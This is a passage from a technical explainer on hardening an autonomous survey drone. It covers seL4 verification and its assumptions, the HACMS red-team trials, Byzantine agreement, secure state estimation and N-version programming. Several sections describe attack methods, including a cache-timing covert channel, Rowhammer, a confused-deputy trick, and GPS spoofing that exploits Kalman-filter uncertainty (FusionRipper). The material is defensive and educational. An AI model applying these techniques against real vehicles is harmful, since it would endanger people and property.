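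The drone's mission computer and flight controller share a battery. A hijacked mission computer could drain the battery by running its processor at full load, or draw enough current to make the voltage dip and restart the flight controller. Separate voltage regulators would prevent the dip, but not the draining. Programs on one chip also share a clock. If the clock stops, so does the timer that enforces their time slots, so designers often add a watchdog, a circuit with its own clock that restarts the processor when the software stops responding.

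Processor cores on the same chip usually share a path to memory. A program on one core can flood that path and slow flight control on another, even if neither can read the other's data. Shared processor circuits can also leak data. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* reports an attack that read the Linux kernel's memory at 338 bytes a second.

The most dangerous shared part may be an update server outside the drone. If one server can replace the software in every partition, whoever controls it controls the whole fleet. Even a mistake in an update can cause widespread failure. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Memory safety alone wouldn't have kept them running, although Tech.eu mentions the outage in making the case for memory-safe chips. The faulty program tried to read memory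 outside its bounds while running inside the operating system's core. A CHERI processor would also have stopped that read, but the computer would have kept running only if the program had been in a compartment that could fail by itself.

The drone's builder can sign flight-control updates and mission updates with different keys, kept on different servers. An attacker who steals the mission key could then take over every mission computer in the fleet, but couldn't replace the gateways that limit them. Trying each update on a few drones first would also catch many mistakes before they reached the rest.

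## What has been proved and tested about partitions?

A bug in the kernel of the drone's mission computer could let an attacker who controls the camera software reach every other partition. Testing can find such bugs but can't show that none remain. Researchers have therefore written mathematical proofs about one small kernel, seL4, and professional hackers have attacked aircraft that rely on it.

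### What the seL4 theorems mean

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code. In July 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian research centre NICTA finished the first main proof, of functional correctness. The theorem is that the C code does only what a written specification allows:

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours that the specification allows

For example, the specification lets a program change a block of memory only if it has the authority to do so. The theorem then rules out any sequence of requests that would get the code to make the change without that authority. It also rules out common classes of programming errors, such as buffer overflows, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*.

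A kernel could follow its specification and still fail to isolate programs if the specification were bad, so later proofs cover isolation directly. The integrity theorem is that a program can change data only where the access policy permits it. Hijacked camera software therefore can't alter the waypoint planner's memory unless the builder gave it permission. A related result, on availability, is that one program can't interfere with another's access to its resources.

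The confidentiality theorem compares two hypothetical runs of the same computer. The planner's partition holds a different secret in each run, but everything the camera software is allowed to read starts out the same. According to the theorem, what the camera software can read remains identical across the two runs, so it can't obtain the secret. The comparison doesn't include how long each step takes.

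Functionally correct code can leak secrets even when its specification preserves confidentiality. For example, if the specification let the kernel hand out any free block of memory, code could choose the block according to a secret and leak that secret while still satisfying the specification. The researchers had to remove such choices from the specification before they could prove confidentiality.

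A further proof shows that the machine code behaves like the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Another covers a start-up program that reads a description of what each partition may use and sets up the capabilities to match.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the kernel took two person-years to design and write, eleven to prove correct, and nine more to improve the proof tools. A computer checks the correctness proof, which is about 480,000 lines long. The kernel is still fast, taking 227 processor cycles to send a one-way message, compared with 206 on a similar unverified kernel.

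### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems hold. The examples in the right-hand column apply those conditions to the survey drone.

| Assumption | How it could fail on the drone |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as the model describes | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the kernel's memory |
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm chips) are correct | The kernel fails to save a register when it switches programs |
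| The kernel manages the caches and the stored address translations correctly | A program keeps using an out-of-date translation |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a correct starting state | The kernel starts with a wrong memory table |
| The researchers found every condition that keeps the kernel's own memory accesses safe | They overlooked one, and the proof checker couldn't notice |
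| Devices with direct memory access (DMA) don't misbehave | The camera overwrites the kernel |
| The builder has configured the partitions correctly | The camera software has write access to the planner's memory |
| For confidentiality only: the model includes every channel that carries information | A program learns a secret by measuring time |

This leaves reviewers with a few small parts to check instead of the whole kernel. The record so far suggests that these are the right parts to check. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but has found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. The Foundation exists to promote seL4, so it isn't a neutral source, though it publishes the defects in detail.

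The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes two flaws that reached verified versions of the kernel. The first let a program with enough authority crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm chips by removing a block of memory from use and then asking the kernel to do cache maintenance on it. Every earlier version had this flaw. The proofs did not rule it out because they assume that cache operations work. The usual toolkits for building seL4 systems don't give programs the necessary authority, so most carefully built systems were probably safe. The second flaw, in the code for switching between programs, let one program overwrite a register value that another was about to read. The proofs also assume that this code is correct.

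After that release, developers audited more of the code that the proofs don't cover. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they thank the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the problems they fixed in version 17.0.0.

CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, has a similar history. Fisher and colleagues write that John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. Some were in CompCert, but only in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware.

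### Which chips and features the proofs cover

Each set of proofs applies to a specific processor type and choice of features. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with announcements from later in 2026.

| Processor (example board) | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm (Jetson TX2) | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 |
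| 64-bit RISC-V (HiFive) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Yes, except for a shortcut that speeds up messages | No | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V with mixed-criticality scheduling | Yes, since 2026 | Not yet | Not yet |

Only the Sabre Lite entry also lists the proofs about machine code and start-up. Mixed-criticality scheduling is for computers that run both urgent and less urgent programs, such as flight control and a vision model.

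None of the verified versions includes the IOMMU, which limits devices' access to memory. The proofs also apply to only one processor core (Heiser, 2026). The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules a project on multi-core proofs to end in the third quarter of 2028.

These gaps affect the design of the drone's mission computer. The Jetson TX2 would suit the job, but it has six processor cores and a graphics processor with direct access to memory, and a vision model would run best using all of them. The builder can run seL4 on one core without the graphics processor, which would make the vision model slow, or use all the hardware and lose part of the guarantee. The builder could also put the vision model on its own chip and keep the small, critical programs on a verified one.

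### Hackers against a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the main practical test. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) ran from 2012 to 2017 and covered ground vehicles and two aircraft: a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. A red team (people hired to attack the machines) tested them before and after engineers rebuilt their software.

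The red team first had six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. The attackers could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the aircraft themselves. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes another attack, in which they used Wi-Fi to get into the Linux system that ran the camera software. Weak memory protection then let them overwrite the drone's encryption keys, and they replaced the ground station with their own.

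Engineers rebuilt the vehicles in three phases of 18 months each. In the first, they rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that prevents memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication. They also proved that every valid message that arrives will eventually reach the motor controller, but this is a weak guarantee for a control loop because it sets no time limit. The red team still failed to take over the quadcopter after another six weeks with full access to the design.

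The second phase is the most relevant to the survey drone. The quadcopter now had a flight computer and a mission computer, which ran seL4 with two partitions. One partition held critical software, including communication with the ground, and the other held Linux and a vision application. Engineers deliberately left the Linux partition unverified because real products contain a lot of software that is impractical to verify. Boeing set up Little Bird in a similar way.

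This time DARPA gave the red team root access to the Linux partition, so it could run any code there with full administrator rights. The team also had the design models, source code and finished programs (Cofer, 2018). After six weeks, the attackers had neither escaped from the partition nor disturbed the flight of either aircraft. In one test they attacked the quadcopter from inside during flight and destroyed its vision application, but it kept flying normally.

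DARPA says the red team later attacked Little Bird in flight with two test pilots on board. This shows the engineers' confidence but adds little evidence about security beyond the six-week test. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that the quadcopter also withstood an open trial at the hacker conference DEF CON.

In the third phase, engineers added a geofence, a program that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. Fisher and colleagues report that neither a camera with preinstalled malware nor a malicious maintenance worker could make Little Bird leave that area.

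### What the red team still found

*The Fracture Project* (2017), by Draper Laboratory, which led the red team, reports that the final vehicles had an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack but still had vulnerabilities. One aircraft violated its geofence. The red team could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had modelled its braking badly. In both cases the specification was wrong, so a program that met it could still behave wrongly.

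Draper also found weaknesses in communications, which DARPA had largely excluded from the programme early on. Some engineers had misunderstood what the verification tools proved, so they believed they had stronger guarantees than they did.

Launchbury and Richards worked at DARPA, which had a stake in the programme's success, and that may explain some of the difference in tone. The accounts also differ because Fisher and colleagues concentrate on whether an attacker could take over the vehicle or escape a partition, whereas Draper counted other ways to make the vehicle misbehave. Both accounts can be right, because a vehicle can violate its geofence without anyone breaking through seL4.

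HACMS excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware. Jamming could still cut the radio link. A government that wants to bring down a helicopter might spend much longer than six weeks trying. The trial also provides little evidence about false but well-formed messages, because the quadcopter could fly without its vision application, whereas the survey drone's vision model helps choose waypoints.

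### From the kernel to the whole drone

Engineers can use a model of the whole design to argue that the drone's partitions together make a safe machine, which the kernel proofs don't establish. AADL, a standard modelling language, describes a machine's processors, buses, memory, devices and programs, and the connections between them. In HACMS, engineers attached a contract to each component in the model, stating what the component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. A tool called AGREE then checked whether the contracts together implied a property of the whole system.

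The zero-trust patterns that Hasan and colleagues wrote in AADL are reusable changes to such a model. Engineers choose patterns according to the security requirements of their system. A filter is a simple example of a pattern. On the survey drone, it would sit in the gateway between the mission computer and the flight-control program. Let *A* be the survey area. The contracts are:

- **Mission computer:** guarantees nothing, because an attacker may control it.
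- **Filter:** guarantees that every waypoint it passes on lies in *A*.
- **Flight control:** assumes that every waypoint it receives lies in *A*.

The property to check is that, for every waypoint *w* that reaches flight control,

w ∈ A

It follows from the filter's guarantee, regardless of what the mission computer sends. If an engineer later connects the mission computer directly to flight control, the check fails because nothing guarantees the waypoints sent over that connection.

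The check covers only the model. On the real drone, someone must also prove or test that the filter's code behaves as the model assumes. The kernel must block every other route to flight control and stop other programs from altering the filter. The seL4 theorems apply to these kernel requirements, provided that the kernel's configuration matches the model. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues generate code and proofs from the architecture to avoid mismatches from copying the design by hand.

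Even a flawless chain can establish the wrong property. This filter would still let an attacker fly the drone into the radio mast, because the corners on either side of the mast both lie in *A*. To prevent this, the engineers would have to write a contract about the drone's path instead of its destinations. The path would have to start from the drone's actual position, because a new waypoint may arrive before the drone has reached the last one.

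### CASE and PROVERS

HACMS depended on experts in formal proof, who are scarce. DARPA's next programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), tried to make the approach repeatable and usable on larger systems. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022) describes the CASE workflow, in which engineers analyse an AADL model to find security requirements, change the design to meet them, generate new components and build the system on seL4. The tools collect the proofs and test results into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system meets its requirements.

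PROVERS, a later DARPA programme, is paying for part of the work on seL4, including moving the mixed-criticality proof to 64-bit Arm. One of its teams, led by Collins Aerospace (2025), ran existing, unmodified software for groups of drones in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a surveillance mission with several drones in a simulation that included real hardware.

That's useful evidence that companies can run their existing software in a partition without rewriting it. But the test measured whether the mission worked and didn't include a red-team attack. The best public evidence from real attackers probably still comes from HACMS, about ten years ago.

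### Leaks through a shared cache

Two programs that can't read each other's memory may still share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Suppose flight control and the mission software share one processor, as on the cheaper drone, and an attacker has planted code in both. The two pieces of code can communicate without any permitted channel:

1. The receiver reads enough of its own data to fill the cache.
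2. When the sender's time slot comes, it reads a lot of other data to send a 1, which pushes the receiver's data out of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The receiver reads its data again and measures how long this takes. A slow read means 1, and a fast read means 0.

This is a covert channel. At one bit per 2.5-millisecond cycle, it carries 400 bits a second, so a 256-bit key would take 0.64 seconds to send. A side channel works similarly, but the sender is a non-malicious program whose memory accesses happen to depend on a secret. Side channels are usually slower and noisier, but the attacker needs to plant code in only one partition.

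An attacker who learns the key that authenticates the operator's orders could crash the drone by ordering it to switch off its motors. seL4's confidentiality theorem doesn't rule out the key leaking through timing, because the theorem doesn't account for time.

The seL4 researchers' answer is called time protection. The kernel gives each partition its own section of the shared cache, and clears the smaller caches that it can't divide whenever it switches partitions. Clearing takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data, so the length of the switch could itself reveal something. The kernel therefore waits before it starts the next program, until

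clock ≥ T₀ + W

where *T₀* is the time at which the switch began and *W* is the longest that it could take. Every switch then appears to last equally long. Heiser (2022), in *seL4 Research Update*, explains that a proof of this step doesn't need a detailed model of the processor's timing. It needs only a clock that never runs backwards, and a proof that the loop doesn't end too early.

The slowdown from clearing and waiting depends on how often the processor switches. The cheaper drone's schedule has 0.1 milliseconds for switching in each cycle and 1.7 for the mission software. If clearing and waiting raised the switching time to 0.3 milliseconds, the mission software would have 1.5 left, and the vision model would process about 12% fewer images. These figures are invented, and a real chip could do better or worse. Each program also has less cache, which may slow it further.

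By 2022, the researchers had proved time protection for a simplified model and were connecting that proof to the kernel proofs, work that was still under way in 2026. Sison (2026) writes that the proof will hold only on hardware that provides suitable operations, such as a reliable way to clear its internal state. Builders who can't wait can keep the most important keys on a separate processor. The survey drone already does this, because its flight controller shares no cache with the mission computer.

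### Flaws below the kernel

The proofs depend on the hardware working correctly, but hardware has bugs too. In an effect called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. If those rows belong to another partition, the program can change that partition's memory without ever accessing a forbidden address. Memory that detects and corrects errors makes this harder but doesn't always prevent it.

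The software inside security chips can also fail. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux* (2026) reports that AI code review found a flaw in the update process of Caliptra, an open-source root of trust (the part of a chip that checks other software before it runs). The flaw could have let Caliptra run unverified firmware. If the root of trust accepts the wrong code, it might then start a modified kernel, and the proofs about the original kernel would no longer apply.

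### Misuse of permitted access

The kernel enforces its policy even when the policy is wrong. If the drone's builder accidentally gives the camera software write access to the planner's memory, the integrity theorem still holds, because the policy allows the write. Generating the configuration from a model prevents copying errors, but an error in the model will still end up in the drone's configuration.

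A program can also be tricked into misusing access it needs. Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to the folder that held the billing records. A user told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy.

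The drone might have one in its storage partition, which saves photographs for the camera software and also stores the planner's list of obstacles. Hijacked camera software could send the storage program a "photograph" to save under the name of the obstacle list. The kernel would allow this because the storage program has permission to write both files, and the planner would then load a list without the radio mast.

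With capabilities, the camera software would have to supply a capability for the file with each request, and the storage program would use only that capability to write. The camera software has no capability for the obstacle list, so the trick would fail. But the storage program's developers have to write it this way, and the kernel proofs don't cover whether they did.

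## How can a machine keep control when some sensors or computers lie?

Suppose someone broadcasts fake satellite signals that make the survey drone appear to be 60 metres east of its real position. Neither partitions nor message codes stop the false position from reaching the flight controller. To notice the error, the flight controller needs another measurement to compare with that position.

Engineers have long installed spare sensors and computers, mostly so that a machine keeps working when a part breaks. Spares also help against attackers, but less than the usual reliability figures suggest, because engineers calculate those figures by assuming that parts fail independently.

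### Two out of three

With two sensors, as on the redesigned 737 MAX, a computer can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is wrong. With three, it can take the middle reading. If three altimeters report 50, 51 and 90 metres, it uses 51. As long as only one altimeter is compromised, the middle value is either a sound reading or lies between two sound ones. The average would be about 64 metres, and an attacker could push it as high as they liked by reporting a larger number. For yes-or-no questions, the computer can take a majority vote, which requires 2f + 1 sensors in total to outvote f compromised ones.

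Computers can vote as well. Suppose the drone had three flight computers, and each motor used the middle value of their three thrust commands. One compromised computer could then have little effect on the thrust, as long as the other two calculated nearly the same command. To do that, they would need the same sensor readings.

### When computers receive different readings

A compromised sensor can spoil the vote by sending different values to different computers. The computers could compare the values they received, but a compromised computer can misreport its own. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) worked out when comparing is enough. They described generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some are traitors, so engineers call a part Byzantine if it may send false or conflicting messages.

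Take an obstacle sensor and two computers, A and B, and assume that at most one of the three is compromised. A receives "clear" from the sensor, while B reports that it received "blocked". This could happen in two ways:

- The sensor is sound and B is misreporting. A should then use "clear".
- The sensor is compromised and sent each computer a different value. A and B should then settle on the same value, whichever it is.

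A receives identical messages in both cases, so if it uses "clear" in one, it must use "clear" in the other. By the same reasoning, B has to use "blocked" when the sensor sends it "blocked". In the second case, two sound computers therefore act on different values. (Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, and refer them to an earlier paper for the rigorous proof.)

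Without signatures, a group can agree despite f compromised members only if it has at least 3f + 1 members. If computers read their own sensors and share the readings, tolerating one compromised computer requires four computers in total. A separate sensor also counts as a member, so one sensor and three computers are enough if at most one of the four is compromised.

With four members, a sensor sends its reading to computers A, B and C. Each computer passes what it received to the other two, then takes the middle of its three values. If C is compromised, A and B each still have two copies of the sensor's reading, so they choose that reading whatever C sends. If the sensor is compromised and sends 50, 60 and 90 metres, all three computers end up with the same three numbers and choose 60, which may be wrong. Agreement ensures only that uncompromised computers work from the same data, so the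 drone would still need several altimeters to get the height right.

Connecting all the computers to one wire doesn't guarantee that they get the same input, because a faulty sensor can produce a voltage that one computer reads as 0 and another as 1. Settling for approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number of members needed, as Lamport and colleagues also proved.

Larger groups need many more messages. With four members, sharing one reading takes 9 messages in two rounds. With seven members, which can tolerate two compromised ones, it takes 156 messages in three rounds, although computers can combine many of them. The rounds also take time, because a computer must wait long enough to be sure that a missing message isn't just late. If messages take up to 0.3 milliseconds and the computers' clocks differ by up to 0.1 milliseconds, each round takes 0.4 milliseconds. Two rounds would use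 0.8 milliseconds of the drone's 2.5-millisecond control cycle.

### What signatures change

Signatures make agreement easier because a compromised B can no longer invent a sensor reading. Suppose the obstacle sensor signs each reading together with a counter, and A and B exchange the signed copies. If the sensor signs both "clear" and "blocked" with the same counter, both computers detect the conflict and can apply the same rule, such as treating the path as blocked. One sensor and two computers are then enough. Lamport and colleagues proved that signatures let the uncompromised members agree however many others are compromised, although tolerating f compromised members still takes f + 1 rounds of messages.

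The proof requires that anyone can check a signature but only its owner can create it. An authentication code made with one key that all the computers share doesn't meet this requirement, so a builder who wants the smaller group needs signatures in every control cycle, even though they are slow.

Signatures also don't reduce the number of computers needed to outvote a compromised one. Motors that use the middle thrust command still need three flight computers, so signatures would only remove the need for a fourth.

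### Why each corrupted sensor counts twice

The votes so far compare readings from a single moment. A machine can also check whether a series of readings fits the way it moves, which lets it combine sensors that measure different things. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, studied how far this can go. Their model, leaving out known control commands, is

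x(t + 1) = A·x(t)

y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t)

Here *x* is the state, such as the drone's position and speed, and *A* describes how the state changes from one step to the next. The readings are *y*, and *C* describes what each sensor measures. The attacker adds *e*, which is zero for uncorrupted sensors and can take any value for corrupted ones. The flight controller has *A* and *C* but no list of which sensors are corrupted.

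A system is observable if a computer can work out its state from sensor readings over time. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) state in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that a computer can always recover the state despite up to q corrupted sensors if, and only if, the system stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed.

An example shows why the number is 2q rather than q. A drone flies along a straight line with two position sensors and three speed sensors, and at most one of the five is corrupted.

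| Sensor | Start | After 1 s | After 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 (metres) | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Position 2 (metres) | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Speed 1, 2 and 3 (metres per second) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The drone may have started at 0 with the second position sensor corrupted, or at 30 with the first one corrupted. Both explanations fit every reading, and each requires only one corrupted sensor. With q corrupted sensors, two competing explanations can involve up to 2q different sensors between them, so the remaining sensors must provide enough information to determine which explanation is right. Here the remaining three measure only speed, which gives no information about where the drone started.

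The drone can't determine its position even though four of its five sensors are uncorrupted. Replacing one speed sensor with a third position sensor makes this possible. After removing any two sensors, at least one position sensor remains, and the change between its readings also gives the speed. If the new sensor reads 0, 10 and 20, the drone must have started at 0, because starting at 30 would require two corrupted sensors rather than one.

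No method can guarantee the right answer once half the sensors or more are corrupted. Fawzi and colleagues proved that when fewer than half are corrupted, recovery is possible for almost all systems, meaning all except a vanishingly small share of the possible values of *A* and *C*. But real machines can easily be among the exceptions. The speed-sensor example above is one, because the readings don't depend on position.

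A more sophisticated controller can't overcome the limit. Fawzi and colleagues also showed that if any controller can stabilise such a system using the corrupted readings, the state can be recovered from those readings.

To recover the state, a computer has to find the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the readings. In the worst case, it must try every possible set. Ten sensors have only 1,024 possible sets, but a hundred, as on a power grid, have more than a computer could check. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the disagreements instead of the number of sensors that disagree. For three altimeters at a single moment, this method gives the middle reading. On some systems, however, it tolerates fewer corrupted sensors than the full search.

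The theorem also assumes perfect sensors, an exact model and an attacker who keeps to the same sensors. Real altimeters are noisy, so an attacker can hide an error no larger than the usual noise. Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) covers noisy systems, and *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the observability condition to nonlinear ones. Both still rely on the system staying observable without some of its sensors.

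### When one cause defeats several sensors

All these results start from a limit on how many parts are compromised. Designers often justify the limit by calculating that several simultaneous failures are very unlikely. Suppose that an attacker compromises each of three sensors with probability p = 0.01 on a given flight. If these events are independent, two-out-of-three voting fails with probability

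3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

which is more than 30 times better than one sensor. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's 0.01 comes from a cause that affects all three, such as a flaw in their common software. The shared cause then has probability 0.001, and each sensor has 0.009 left of its own. The vote fails with probability

0.001 + 3(0.009)²(0.991) + (0.009)³ ≈ 0.0012

This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or attack disables several supposedly independent parts together. It makes the vote about four times as likely to fail, and it also changes what is worth buying:

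| Design | No shared cause | A hundredth shared | A tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.0012 |
| Three out of five | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

When a tenth of the risk is shared, going from three sensors to five of the same kind reduces the failure probability only from 0.0012 to 0.0010. Keeping three sensors and cutting the shared part to a hundredth reduces it to 0.0004. Three identical GPS receivers on one drone would be little better than one against spoofing, because a false signal that fools one will probably fool all three.

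Engineers can estimate the shared fraction for breakdowns from maintenance records, but no comparable records exist for deliberate attacks. The table is therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting how often a design will fail.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

To avoid a common flaw, separate teams can write the software so that no two computers run the same program, an approach called N-version programming. The idea comes from spare hardware, where parts that wear out tend to fail independently. But mistakes in software design aren't necessarily independent, according to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

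In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. According to Ganssle, a writer on embedded systems, many versions failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the problem they had set.

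Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that several failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A likely reason is that everyone finds the same parts of a problem hard.

Separate versions can still help. In the table above, voting is eight times better than a single sensor even when a tenth of the risk is shared. But the experiment means that a designer can't just multiply the failure rates of separately written programs and present the result as evidence of safety.

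Cost used to limit N-version programming mostly to safety-critical systems, but language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and people have started experimenting with them again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). It is an open question whether those versions fail independently. Versions from one model could easily share its tendencies, and if they all use the same open-source library, one flaw in it could let an attacker into every version.

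### How sensor fusion can fail

Different kinds of sensors usually offer better protection than copies of one, because an attack that works on GPS doesn't work on a camera. Most self-driving systems combine GPS, inertial sensors and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses for comparison with a stored map. Many researchers long expected this approach, called sensor fusion, to defeat GPS spoofing.

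The usual method is a Kalman filter. It keeps an estimate *x* of the position and a variance *P*, which is large when the filter is unsure. When a new reading *z* with variance *R* arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = x + K(z − x), where K = P / (P + R)

Before doing so, it usually tests whether the reading is too far off to believe. A common rule rejects the reading if

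(z − x)² / (P + R) > 3.84

Both steps depend on *P*, so a filter that has become unsure is much easier to mislead. Suppose the GPS readings have a typical error of 0.2 metres, which makes *R* equal to 0.04:

| | Confident filter (typical error 0.1 m) | Unsure filter (typical error 0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the difference that it adopts | 20% | 86% |
| Largest difference that passes the test | 0.44 m | 1.06 m |
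| Largest shift from one false reading | 0.09 m | 0.91 m |

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found this weakness in the fusion software of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. They first searched for the most damaging 10-second attack at each point of a recorded drive. In 76% of cases, even that attack couldn't shift the estimated position by 0.9 metres, roughly enough to put a car off a local road. Fusion usually helped because the lidar delivered five positions for every one from GPS and kept correcting the error.

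But in 14% of cases the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres. These attacks began when the filter's position estimate was uncertain, for example because the lidar couldn't match its surroundings well to the map. The false GPS readings pulled the estimate so far off that the lidar's correct positions failed the outlier test, which is meant to remove bad readings. The filter then discarded the lidar positions and used GPS alone, which the researchers call a take-over effect.

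An attacker using FusionRipper doesn't need to know in advance when the filter's position estimate will be uncertain. The attacker follows the car and broadcasts a small, constant GPS error. Most of the time the car hardly reacts, but when it begins to drift, the attacker increases the error exponentially. If the false position is too far to the right, the car steers left to correct it. The car's cameras don't necessarily help, because such systems use them to detect obstacles and rely on the fusion software for the car's position on the road.

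FusionRipper put the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the wrong lane in at least 91% when tested on six recordings of real drives, with up to two minutes for each attack. Those figures use the attack settings that worked best for each recording. When the attacker had to find good settings beforehand, the rates were about 84% and 81%.

According to Synced (2021), the researchers told 29 companies about the flaw before publication. Of these, 17 had begun to investigate and one was working on a fix.

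### Spoofing since 2025

Five years later, the same kind of attack still worked on Apollo's fusion software. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) that it works better when the attacker takes the car's motion into account. They disagree with Shen, Won and colleagues, who had found no significant link between the inertial readings and the take-over effect. In the 2025 tests, a car that was turning and changing speed had a 16.7% chance of a take-over, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to how acceleration and rotation enter the filter's predictions.

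They therefore timed their attacks for when the car was accelerating or cruising at high speed:

| Attack | FusionRipper | Timed to the car's motion |
|---|---|---|
| Car leaves the road | 59.5%, in 20.2 seconds on average | 82%, in 16.6 seconds |
| Car enters the wrong lane | 45.5%, in 24.5 seconds | 73.5%, in 21.8 seconds |

FusionRipper did much worse here than in the 2020 paper, perhaps partly because the earlier figures used the best settings for each recording. The new attack also doesn't require a car to follow the victim all the way. Instead of waiting for the right moment, an attacker could brake sharply in front of the victim, which would then have to speed up again.

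Attackers can also target the lidar. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) attacks systems that find a car's position by matching lidar scans to a map. An attacker with a laser can add a wall that isn't there or hide real objects behind noise. An earlier attempt that did this at random had little effect on the car's estimated position along or across the road. *SLAMSpoof* instead guides the attack with a score for how easily false points would disrupt the matching. This weakens sensor fusion, because the lidar usually corrects a false GPS position.

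There is less evidence on drones that find their position by tracking features in camera images. *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones* (Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) examines how a false position affects the whole flight, but it describes work in progress. An attack on position tracking is different from a vision model misinterpreting a genuine image, though the same camera may be exposed to both.

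Defences have to deal with the take-over effect in particular. In 2021, the FusionRipper team had no fundamental solution. Synced reports that, as stopgaps, they recommended detecting spoofed GPS signals, using a camera to check the car's position against the lane markings, and making an emergency stop if something was wrong. They also advised companies to keep safety drivers in their test cars.

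The camera check seems the most promising of these, because lane markings don't depend on satellites or on the lidar's map. The fusion software could also stop treating every rejected reading as noise. If a lidar that has been reliable for an hour fails the outlier test ten times in a row, the filter's own estimate may be wrong, and the car should at least raise an alarm. This wouldn't help against an attacker who controlled both sensors and kept their readings consistent.

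### What the survey drone can tolerate

The drone has only GPS and inertial sensors to find its position. The inertial sensors would expose a sudden jump of 60 metres, but not a slow pull. If an accelerometer is off by a constant 0.05 metres per second squared, the position computed from it alone is wrong by

½ · 0.05 · t²

after *t* seconds. That is 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. A spoofer who moves the false position slowly enough can therefore hide the movement in the error that the flight controller already expects from its inertial sensors.

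With a second source of position, the flight controller could detect the attack but not tell which source was false. It needs three sources to keep navigating when one is corrupted, as in the example with the position and speed sensors. The builder could add a camera that compares the ground with a stored map, and radio beacons at known points around the survey area. Both would need their own connections to the flight controller. If their readings went through the mission computer, an attacker who controlled that computer could falsify two of the three sources and outvote GPS.

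Three sources might be too heavy or expensive for a small survey drone. Two would be cheaper, but the builder has to decide what the drone should do when they disagree, since it can't pull over like a car. Extra sensors don't help if the attacker controls the flight controller, which combines their readings and commands the motors.

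## What limits the harm when the main controller cannot be trusted?

A hijacked mission computer could direct the survey drone into the radio mast even when redundant sensors help the drone find its position. The flight controller can prevent this if it predicts where each command would take the drone and has a safer manoeuvre ready. In this design, called run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor checks a complex controller and can switch control to a backup.

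### Sha's Simplex architecture

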